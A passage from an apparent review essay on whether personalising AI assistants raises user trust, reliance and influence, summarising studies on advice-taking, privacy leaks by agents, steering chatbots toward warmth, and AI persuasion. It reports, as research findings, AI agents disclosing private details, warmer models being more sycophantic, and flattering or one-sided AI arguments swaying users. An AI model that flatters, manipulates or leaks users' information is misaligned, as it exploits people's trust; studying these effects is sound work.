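Studies of other chatbots are inconclusive. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in a chatbot at 3.85 after using it, compared with 3.57 for their trust in AI generally beforehand. Using the chatbot may not have caused the difference, since people could have trusted it more than AI in general from the start. In contrast, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis (2021) in which participants had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They found it less socially attractive and disclosed less to it over time.

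A likely reason for the difference is that people learn what a system is like by using it, and some systems seem better as people get to know them while others don't. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 users of Snapchat's My AI for four weeks. Users' trust in it depended on how able and humanlike it seemed, how it conversed, how transparent it was, whether they worried about privacy, and how much they trusted Snapchat itself.

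### Personalisation that reveals secrets

More personalisation can reduce trust when people worry about privacy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 people in the United States. Each gave personal information to an AI agent, a program that can act on someone's behalf, which then spoke for them in a simulated group chat. The chat was either a work meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a family trip with two relatives. Beforehand, participants marked some of the information as things the others in the chat should not know.

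Some agents could use all the personal information, including the marked items, some could use only the unmarked items, and the rest had none. People trusted the agents with full access least. Trust was 0.97 points higher for agents with no personal information and 0.88 points higher for agents with only the unmarked items.

Everyone whose agent had full access encountered at least one item they had wanted kept private, so their trust probably fell because of the leak rather than the tailoring itself. But tailoring that respected people's wishes did not clearly raise trust, since people trusted the agent that used only permitted information about as much as the one that had no personal information.

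The experiment also varied how far the agent could act without the user. One version needed approval for every message, while a fully autonomous version sent them all as the user watched. A third, risk-contingent version sent messages itself but stopped to ask the user whenever a separate model flagged something sensitive. Compared with requiring approval for every message, the risk-contingent version raised trust by 0.49 points and shrank the effect of personalisation on trust. Full autonomy made no significant difference.

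Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feeling of control. People felt more in control with the risk-contingent agent than when they had to approve every message, although they actually had less control. They were also somewhat better at spotting leaks, which 68% correctly identified, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who only watched. Constant requests for approval may tire people so they stop reading closely, while an occasional request shows them where to look. The warnings have to be reliable, though. The detector missed some disclosures, and people who experienced this reported trust 0.58 points lower.

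These were short conversations with invented colleagues and relatives, and a real leak might well damage trust more. The result also applies only partly to an assistant like Denise's, because Zhang and colleagues studied the fear of what other people will learn. When her assistant brings up her father in a reply about payroll, only she can see it, though she may still find it intrusive.

### Could the trial have missed an effect?

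One possible objection to the null results from Google DeepMind is that the personalisation was too weak to matter. To check this, the trial had participants rate whether the chatbot seemed to know them and whether its replies felt personal. The memory group scored 0.67 standard deviations above the control group, and the profile group 0.79. People did notice the personalisation, although the chatbots had instructions to be subtle about it.

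If the emotional-support survey's coefficient of 0.26 were purely causal, making a chatbot feel 0.79 standard deviations more personal should raise trust by about 0.2. In the trial, the profile group's first ratings of competence were almost identical to the control group's. A rough calculation from the reported variances puts a difference of 0.2 just outside the margin of error. Competence is only one part of trust, and relationship advice is only one form of emotional support. Still, the gap between the predicted and observed effects suggests that some of the survey's correlation arises because people who trust a chatbot see it as more personal, or because people who like a chatbot rate it higher on both.

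However, users could notice that a chatbot mentioned their circumstances without getting better advice from it, and ratings of usefulness rose no faster in the personalised groups. The tailoring also relied entirely on text in the model's context and on facts that users had stated. Fine-tuning on a user's preferences might have a larger effect, as might the explanations matched to a person's background that *Personalized to Persuade* examines. The null results are evidence against the claim that any noticeable personalisation raises trust, but personalisation that makes answers substantially better might still do so.

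The assigned topics are a more serious problem for the trial. Memory is most useful when a person returns to the same unresolved problem, as Denise does with her father and the job offer. Participants had a new subject every day, and the model had instructions to keep to it, so much of the information from Monday may have been of little use on Thursday. Participants were also paid to return for compulsory daily sessions, so the trial could not measure whether people choose to open an assistant because it already has the background.

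Five days may also be too short. With memory, closeness rose by an estimated 0.03 points more per session on the seven-point scale, but the margin of error runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. If the trend stayed linear, memory at the upper end would add less than half a point over the five days but more than two points over a month of daily use. At the lower end, it would slowly reduce closeness. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fast effect but tells us little about a slow one.

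Longer studies have mostly examined other questions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people that did not vary personalisation. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people for a month and gave its chatbot the logs of earlier weekly chats, but it aimed to track how relationships with the chatbot changed, not to compare chatbots with and without memory. A trial that made this comparison over several months, let people choose their own topics and measured trust directly would be a much more demanding test of whether personalisation raises trust.

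## Does trust raise reliance?

Suppose Denise comes to trust her assistant more, for whatever reason. If the second premise is right, she will consult it more often and act on its output more readily. Testing this requires measuring behaviour separately from attitude.

### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments use a procedure that psychologists developed to study human advice. A participant answers a question alone, receives advice and then gives a final answer. When the question has a fixed set of options, the simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the participant adopts the adviser's answer. Researchers leave out cases where the participant and adviser agreed from the start, because a participant who keeps the same answer in those cases may not have relied on the advice.

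When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If Denise plans to order 40 kg of flour but orders 55 kg after the assistant recommends 60 kg, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she followed it completely.

Neither measure shows whether she was wise to rely on the advice. Researchers who know the right answers can split the disagreements into two groups. Appropriate reliance on the AI is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right. Appropriate reliance on oneself is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

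Suppose Denise sorts receipts into those the bakery can claim against tax and those it can't, and she and the assistant disagree about ten of them. The assistant is right about six. She switches to the assistant's answer on five of those six and on three of the four she had right. Her switch rate is 80%, her appropriate reliance on the AI is 83% and her appropriate reliance on herself is 25%. She finishes with six right answers, the same as if she had accepted all the assistant's answers. If she had switched on all six and on only two of the other four, her switch rate would still be 80%, but she would have eight right answers.

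All these measures start once the advice is on the screen. They don't record how often Denise opens the assistant or which tasks she brings to it, although the feedback loop depends on both.

### Trust after one problem and reliance on the next

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) looked at how people's trust in an AI after one problem related to what they did on the next. Two groups of 30 graduates answered two-option school science questions, and 20 doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. Everyone worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI that gave an answer and a confidence level. For the doctors and one science group, the AI was right 71% of the time and its stated confidence matched its accuracy. The other science group had an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated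 from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

People who had just reported more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. The correlation between trust and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups. Trust also correlated positively with accepting wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78) and negatively with rejecting correct advice (−0.90 to −0.74). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Accepting a wrong diagnosis may not always have made a doctor's answer worse, because with four options a doctor can switch from one wrong diagnosis to another.

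The correlations are so high partly because of how Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them. They pooled the disagreements of everyone in a group, sorted them by the preceding trust score, and correlated each score with the average switch rate at that score. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within each person. Suppose one participant always reports a trust of 9 and accepts 80% of the advice, while another always reports 3 and accepts 30%. Their pooled data would show a perfect correlation, although neither person's trust changed.

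Such differences could easily arise. For example, someone who knows little science has good reason both to trust the AI and to take its advice. But Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance, so trusting personalities are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. They also tried to estimate people's trust from records of the interactions alone, and couldn't reliably identify when it was low or high. That should have been easier if trust and behaviour changed closely together from one decision to the next.

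### Following advisers with good and bad records

Experimenters can't set someone's trust directly, but they can vary how trustworthy that person's adviser is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size.

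Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. They didn't know that the adviser had been instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, an unhelpful one in none, and a mixed one in two. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, so the share of participants who adopted its answer is a switch rate. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

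| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 adults) | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
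| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments used the question that each participant felt least sure about, chosen from either their right or their wrong answers. Average confidence in those answers was just over 20%, which helps to explain why switching was so common. The third experiment used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. So the 67% who followed the helpful adviser gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of, because a good record had led them to overrely on the adviser.

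Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the unhelpful AI persuaded more people than the helpful one, 48% against 38%, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.35). In the second experiment, the rates were almost identical in all three groups. The third experiment randomly assigned both feedback and the adviser's record, so the contrast between results with and without feedback can't come from different kinds of students taking part at different times.

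People without feedback resisted false arguments more often than true ones. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the AI won 88% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet by the fifth conversation, people who had heard four false arguments were no more wary than those who had heard four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

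### Whether the good record worked through trust

Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's record, and trust is only one possible route from a good record to reliance. Participants may have learned that the adviser's answer was a good clue, as someone might learn that a barometer is accurate. The third experiment tested this by giving one group a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer instead of a conversation. If trust depended on rapport or on the quality of the arguments, a good record should have mattered less for these hints. It had a similar effect on switching, but its effect on the change in people's confidence, a finer measure, was smaller for hints and narrowly significant.

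This is a problem for the idea that people rely on an AI because conversation makes them feel close to it. It is less of a problem for the second premise, because competence trust largely means expecting an adviser to be right.

In the fourth experiment, however, a good record barely helped when the adviser was another participant, though it was as good a clue as the AI's. People had noticed the human advisers' records, since they estimated that the helpful ones made fewer errors. But the human advisers often argued badly even for true answers, and one claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". These poor explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record. The AI could support a correct answer with mathematics and general principles, and a good record raised its switch rate from 55% to 90%.

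### Reliance that starts high

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. After four helpful conversations it won 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and to defer to the AI once it had proved itself. In the first experiment, which gave people feedback, the mixed adviser's success fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations, and the unhelpful adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, reliance showed no trend in any group. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in AI rather than gain it.

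That conclusion is a little too strong. In the fourth experiment, most of the claims the AI argued for in the first conversations were true, compared with half in the last, and true claims are easier to argue for. Jones and colleagues also compared the last conversation with first conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be arguing for a falsehood. In that comparison, a helpful record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), but they had not planned the comparison, and a broader version of it was not statistically significant. A helpful record may well increase the AI's success, which was already high in the first conversations.

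The difference affects how much the feedback loop can increase reliance. If trust builds up from a low level, each good experience can raise reliance a little, and personalisation has plenty of room to contribute. If people already accept 83% of the advice they disagree with, extra trust can add at most 17 percentage points. Reliance would then start close to its plateau, and it would mostly change by falling when people discover errors.

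Personalisation could still matter in that case by making trust harder to lose. If Denise forgives mistakes because the assistant seems to understand her, she will keep relying on it more than she would on an impersonal one. An experiment that gave people only good advice would miss this effect, because reliance on the two assistants would differ only after they had made mistakes. Jones and colleagues did not vary personalisation, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

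How often people consult an assistant also has more room to grow than how often they accept its answers. Denise might accept nearly everything it tells her in the first week and still go from asking two questions a week to twenty. The participants in these experiments couldn't choose how often to consult the assistant. They had five short conversations in one sitting, on questions someone else had picked, with no reward for being right.

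Errors can reduce reliance only where the user finds out about them. Denise would usually notice a broken spreadsheet formula within seconds. If the assistant misjudges her brother, she may never find out, and if the job it encouraged her to take goes badly, she could blame many things other than the advice. Her reliance is therefore most likely to decrease on subjects where errors are easy to see.

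### Weeks and years of use

Longer studies suggest that trust and reliance can change at different rates. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation from Eindhoven (2025), combines five studies. Three used repeated legal decisions to examine accuracy, explanations and the timing of errors. In the fourth, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks with an AI whose performance changed. The fifth was a set of interviews with logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years.

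Trust and reliance were related in these studies but changed differently over time. Some early experiences led people to keep relying too much or too little for a while after the AI's performance had changed. Someone whose assistant does well in the first week may therefore keep using it as before when it gets worse, even if they have begun to trust it less. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with the system. Errors would then reduce reliance less, and according to the dissertation, it may not always be appropriate for trust to recover.

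By contrast, a study that surveyed more than 1,000 American users six times over ten months found that they became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. These findings come from a summary by WRKdefined, a podcast network, of an article on the study.

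The study appears to be a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen. The institute's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* covers voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ehrhardt's conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, reports that 1,007 people answered the first survey in late 2024 and 434 answered the sixth in mid-2025.

Average willingness can fall even if the second premise is true. According to the summary, people with more trust were consistently more willing to delegate and disclose. Trust could raise each person's reliance while other things, such as bad experiences or worries about privacy, lowered the average. A reinforcing loop can also run downwards, with less trust leading to less use. But the fall is evidence against the idea that ordinary use leads most people to rely on AI more and more, and it was steepest for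 the personal matters in which Denise became most involved.

The decline also has weaknesses as evidence. More than half of the original participants had left by the last survey, and those who stayed may not represent the rest. Willingness is also an intention rather than behaviour, and people may use an assistant more while telling a survey that they would rather not. The summary explains the trend as calibration, with people learning what AI is good for, but willingness would also decline if people were becoming too distrustful.

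Ehrhardt's planned analysis comes closer to testing whether trust raises reliance. It would test whether a rise in a person's trust above their own average over the six surveys predicts more willingness to delegate in the next survey. The abstract describes these tests but reports no results.

### Attachment that grew as appeal faded

People can also come to rely on an assistant because they are attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with a chatbot whose friendliness they could adjust. They used a steering vector, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by a number called λ, to a language model's internal calculations. A higher λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, so that it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows interest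 in the user. A negative λ makes it cold and formal. Users can't easily talk the model out of either manner, whereas they often can when a developer sets it with written instructions.

In the main trial, 1,996 British adults had at least one conversation with one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ between −1 and +1. Kirk and colleagues asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British government policy, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session, then answered questions again after about a month.

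More friendliness was better only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

rating = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

and found that b was positive while c and d were negative. Close to λ = 0, a little more warmth raises ratings, but as λ grows the negative terms catch up and the curve turns down. Liking, engagement and attachment peaked at around λ = 0.5, while the most effusive version put people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models, the median model released in 2025 behaved like their own at about λ = 0.28, on the rising part of the curve.

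After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because the friendly versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. But separation distress rose during the month in every group, most steeply with the friendly versions. Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and agreement averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions.

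Kirk and colleagues compare this to the separation of "wanting" from "liking" in research on addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. But most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may partly be ordinary sadness about losing it. They also classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. However, about 68% of participants showed rising distress and 41% showed falling liking, so 28% would have shown both by chance if the two trends were unrelated. The difference between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a cold one.

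The friendly versions also raised Kirk and colleagues' reliance score by 2.7 points. The score combines how much people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and how much they said they had used its information or advice. Yet people rated the friendly versions no more helpful than the cold ones. This suggests that attachment can increase reliance even when people don't find the assistant more useful, though the effect is small and based on self-reports. The friendly versions were also more sycophantic in tests, so their tendency to agree with people may explain part of the increase.

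People who discussed their emotional lives scored higher on the same measure than those who discussed policy, by a larger gap of 8.6 points, even though they found their conversations less helpful. The wording of the questions is a likely reason for this gap, since a debate about government policy gives someone very little advice to act on.

In this trial, memory didn't make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, although people clearly noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, people with the memory version gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those without it. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. Some people who call their chatbot personalised in surveys may therefore be describing how friendly it is.

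### When reliance and trust come apart

People may rely on an AI they distrust when they have no good alternative. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the unhelpful AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them had followed its advice in the last conversation. They had little confidence in their own answers, like Denise on the night the tax return is due. The two figures are not fully comparable, because participants gave the rating after learning whether the last piece of advice was right, and some may have lowered it because the AI had just misled them. Participants' lack of knowledge also does not fully explain why they followed the AI. When there are only two options, a person can make good use of an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four by picking the other answer.

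Convenience may explain some of the rest. Resisting a fluent argument takes effort, and across the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, while people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not. Flattery may also play a part. People were more likely to be persuaded when the AI's first message flattered them, although Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random.

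Habit is harder to find in this evidence. The Eindhoven dissertation found that early experiences anchor behaviour, which could reflect either habit or a first impression that people revise slowly. To separate the two, a researcher would have to lower people's trust in an assistant they use every day and see whether they still open it.

People can also trust an assistant without relying on it. Denise may be sure that the assistant would write a good letter to her father and still want to write it herself. Such reluctance could be one reason willingness to delegate fell most for personally meaningful activities in the American survey.

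Because reliance has these other causes, personalisation can increase it without increasing trust. Denise might open the assistant more often because it already has the background. Every extra conversation would still give it more to remember. A questionnaire about trust would not detect this version of the loop, because her trust could stay the same throughout.

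## Does reliance increase influence?

An assistant's influence can grow in two ways. Denise can bring it more decisions, which increases its reach, or each piece of advice can move her further, which means that her susceptibility has increased. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

influence = decisions she consults it on × share of advice she follows × average change per decision when she follows it.

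Suppose Denise asks about ten purchases for the bakery in one month. She follows the advice on 60% of them, and each time it raises or lowers her spending by £20. The assistant's influence on her spending is 10 × 0.6 × £20, or £120. Two months later she asks about twenty purchases and responds to the advice as before. The influence has doubled to £240, but her susceptibility, the average effect of one consultation, is still £12. A researcher who measured how much a single piece of advice changed her spending would find no difference between the two months.

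Doubling reach won't always double influence. Denise may have started by asking about the purchases she was least sure of, so each time she follows advice on the other ten, her spending may change by only £5. Her total would then rise from £120 to £150. Influence could also more than double if she went from asking about flour to asking about job offers. The formula leaves out advice that she rejects but that still changes her decision.

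A user's reliance on an assistant can be measured by how many decisions she consults it about and what share of its advice she follows. If following the advice changes what she does, more reliance gives the assistant more influence simply because it affects more of her decisions. Whether relying on an assistant also makes people more susceptible to its influence is a separate question.

### Following advice after one conversation

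*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people act on an AI's advice in their own lives. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

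People did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used language models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was. More than 60% of people reported following it even when the stakes were high. The rate was lowest, at 62%, among people who described their problem as very severe.

These figures don't measure how much the chatbot influenced people, since it may have advised some of them to do what they already planned. The gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure it either, because every group talked to an AI and advice about hobbies is different from advice about careers. People may also have claimed to follow advice because they thought the researchers hoped they would. However, people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the advice changed some behaviour, because surprising advice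 is less likely to match what someone already planned.

The trial also tested personalisation by giving half of the chatbots that discussed problems access to the participant's demographic details, questionnaire answers and background on the problem. This raised the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points. The personalised chatbots did not give more advice, so their advice may have fitted people's circumstances better. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for commercial assistants that remember hundreds of conversations, but they did not test this.

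Akbulut and colleagues found no such increase in their trial, but they asked people about willingness straight after each conversation, whereas Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People with personalised chatbots did a little better at follow-up than those with unpersonalised ones, but no better than the hobby group. Roughly 6–8% of people in each condition became markedly worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, with no detectable difference between conditions. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them, so a chatbot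 without one might do worse.

People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than people who didn't, and their wellbeing improved more. But the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway. A feedback loop may depend more on whether the user thinks the advice helped than on whether it did. Denise would have little reason to consult the assistant less if she felt better whenever she took its advice.

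### Does a history of use make people easier to persuade?

Researchers could test directly whether reliance increases influence by randomly assigning some people to use an assistant for several months and others to go without it, then having the assistant give everyone the same new advice. No experiment seems to have done this, and the evidence on susceptibility is limited. In the closest study, Jones and colleagues found that people who get feedback follow an adviser with a good record more than one with a bad record, but the advisers built those records within a single sitting.

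In the advice-following trial, experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to report following the advice. Experience may have made them more receptive, but people who were already receptive may also have used chatbots more. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations either, because everyone in it had the same number of conversations.

Researchers could use the published data from *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) to test whether people change their minds more in weeks when they trust language models more than they usually do. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to one of four language models once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Before each conversation, they rated their trust in language models, and afterwards they rated how far their opinion had changed.

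The data are less suited to showing whether people become more susceptible with use. Each participant kept the same topic for all four weeks, so the model may have used its best arguments in the first conversation. Opinion change could then shrink even as people became more receptive. The study also had no comparison group that first used the model in week four. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and they may have been unusually willing to listen to an AI.

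Influence on a single belief can also build up without any rise in susceptibility. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's political opinions remained a month after it had tried to change them. Suppose one conversation moves Denise's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any change survives each month. If she has one such conversation every month, her opinion will have moved 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and eventually almost 17, even though each conversation still moves her by only 10. This assumes the arguments remain as persuasive when she hears them again, which they may not.

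### An assistant that argued against experts

*Personalized to Persuade* describes an experiment from May 2026 which found that a tailored assistant was neither more trusted nor more persuasive than an untailored one. Both effects would be expected if personalisation increased influence through trust. The 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended a budget that set money aside for the project's risks, leaving less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

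Participants then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its arguments were the same for everyone, but it presented them in four ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and it either did or did not contextualise its explanations with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. For example, it might explain flood risk to a bookkeeper in terms of accounts. Afterwards, participants made their decision and rated their confidence again.

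The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral, untailored version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Contextualisation alone may have been less persuasive because personal references seemed out of place in a neutral tone. Contextualisation also made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither cue alone had a significant effect, though the interaction between them remained.

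The cues made no detectable difference to decisions. In all four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed to approval, so most people who switched moved in the direction the assistant argued for. The assistant never told people what to decide, but each answer ended by encouraging them to reconsider the budget. The city was fictional, so participants had nothing at stake in the decision.

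People with more competence trust lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. Among people with the same level of competence trust, those with more emotional trust, meaning they felt more comfortable relying on the assistant, lost less confidence. These two associations nearly cancelled out, so someone who scored one point higher on both seven-point scales lost only about half a point more confidence in the experts. Neither warmth nor contextualisation significantly changed either kind of trust.

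### What a failed mediation test shows

The researchers then ran a mediation test, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. It multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b,

where a is the effect of contextualisation on trust, and b is the relationship between trust and persuasion among people who had the same version of the assistant. For competence trust, b was positive, but a was close to zero, so the indirect effect was too. The same happened with warmth.

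Contextualisation did not change people's trust in this experiment, which is evidence that it did not work through trust. The result also counts against the premise that personalisation raises trust. But because trust did not change, the experiment can't show how a change would have affected persuasion, and it leaves open whether trust and reliance raise influence.

The study also does not rule out an effect through trust in other settings. The indirect effect of contextualisation through trust was between −0.025 and 0.012, compared with a total effect of −0.154, so trust can explain little of the average effect here. But most people finished the whole study in about 12 minutes, which gave trust little time to grow. The indirect effect could also average near zero if personal references reassured some people and annoyed others.

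Even a successful mediation test would not have proved that trust caused persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned each participant's assistant, but not how much that person trusted it, and they measured trust after the decision. Someone who had just sided with the assistant might have rated it as trustworthy to justify the choice. A general liking for AI could also have raised both trust and persuasion.

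A stronger test changes trust directly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT, which corrected an economic misconception they held. Some first read a message claiming that the model was biased against their political party. This lowered their trust and made the correction 28% less effective than it was after a neutral message. So credibility matters, but most of the correction's effect remained. The message may have worked partly by making people look for slanted arguments, rather than by lowering their trust in the assistant as a whole. The experiment also only lowered trust, and raising Denise's trust above its usual level might have a smaller effect or none.

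### Why studies of tailored persuasion disagree

Earlier research seemed to show that tailoring makes AI much more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated social and political questions with GPT-4 or another person, and GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal information about them. The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 British participants, found only a small benefit from tailoring. The table compares these results with those of the two experiments above that tested tailoring.

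| Study | Information used for tailoring | Compared with | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (first two experiments) | Personality | An advertisement for people with the opposite trait | People preferred the matching advertisement for three of four traits |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts, including political affiliation | GPT-4 without them | Odds of greater agreement up 49% (margin −3% to +128%) |
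| Hackenburg and colleagues | Existing opinion and reasons for it, in some versions also demographics | Models without this information | 0.43 points more persuasion out of 100 (margin 0.22 to 0.64) |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Job, studies and hobbies | The same arguments without personal references, in a neutral tone | About 7 points less persuasion out of 100 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Demographics, questionnaire answers and details of the problem | The same chatbot without them | 4 percentage points more people reported following advice |

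Much of the disagreement comes from what the tailored message is compared with. In the first experiments by Matz and colleagues, extraverts and introverts chose between an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts and one written for introverts. If an extravert would rate the matching advertisement and a generic one 5 out of 10, and the mismatched one 3, they would choose the matching one even though tailoring had not improved on the generic one.

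In Salvi and colleagues' original comparison, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher with a tailored GPT-4 than with a human who had no personal information. That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI, so the right comparison for tailoring is with GPT-4 that had no personal information. The researchers originally reported that this difference was significant (p = 0.04), but withdrew the claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives the right value as p = 0.07. The study is too small to settle whether tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive, since the margin of error includes both a slight disadvantage and a doubling of the odds.

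The studies also measured different outcomes. In Matz and colleagues' first experiment, participants judged which advertisement was more effective. According to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, viewing a message more positively often goes together with attitude change but does not necessarily cause it. Matz and colleagues' later experiments also measured outcomes such as willingness to pay, so this distinction explains only part of the disagreement.

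Researchers disagree about what kind of information is needed for tailoring to work. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that political messages GPT-4 tailored to people's demographics were no more persuasive than generic ones. It suggests this may be because the best case for a policy is the same for everyone, or because GPT-4 misjudges what particular groups believe. Teeny and Matz replied that this did not rule out AI making personalised persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed, noting that they had tested one model and one style of prompt. Teeny and Matz have also argued that tailoring should work only when it targets characteristics that matter to the person, such as personality or moral values.

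That could explain why demographics alone did little. It explains the 2025 result less well, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's own reasons for their opinion. They tried three methods: putting the information in the prompt, fine-tuning models on personalised conversations, and training a separate model to choose the most persuasive reply for each person. None added more than 1 point. However, they did not tailor messages to personality or moral values. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

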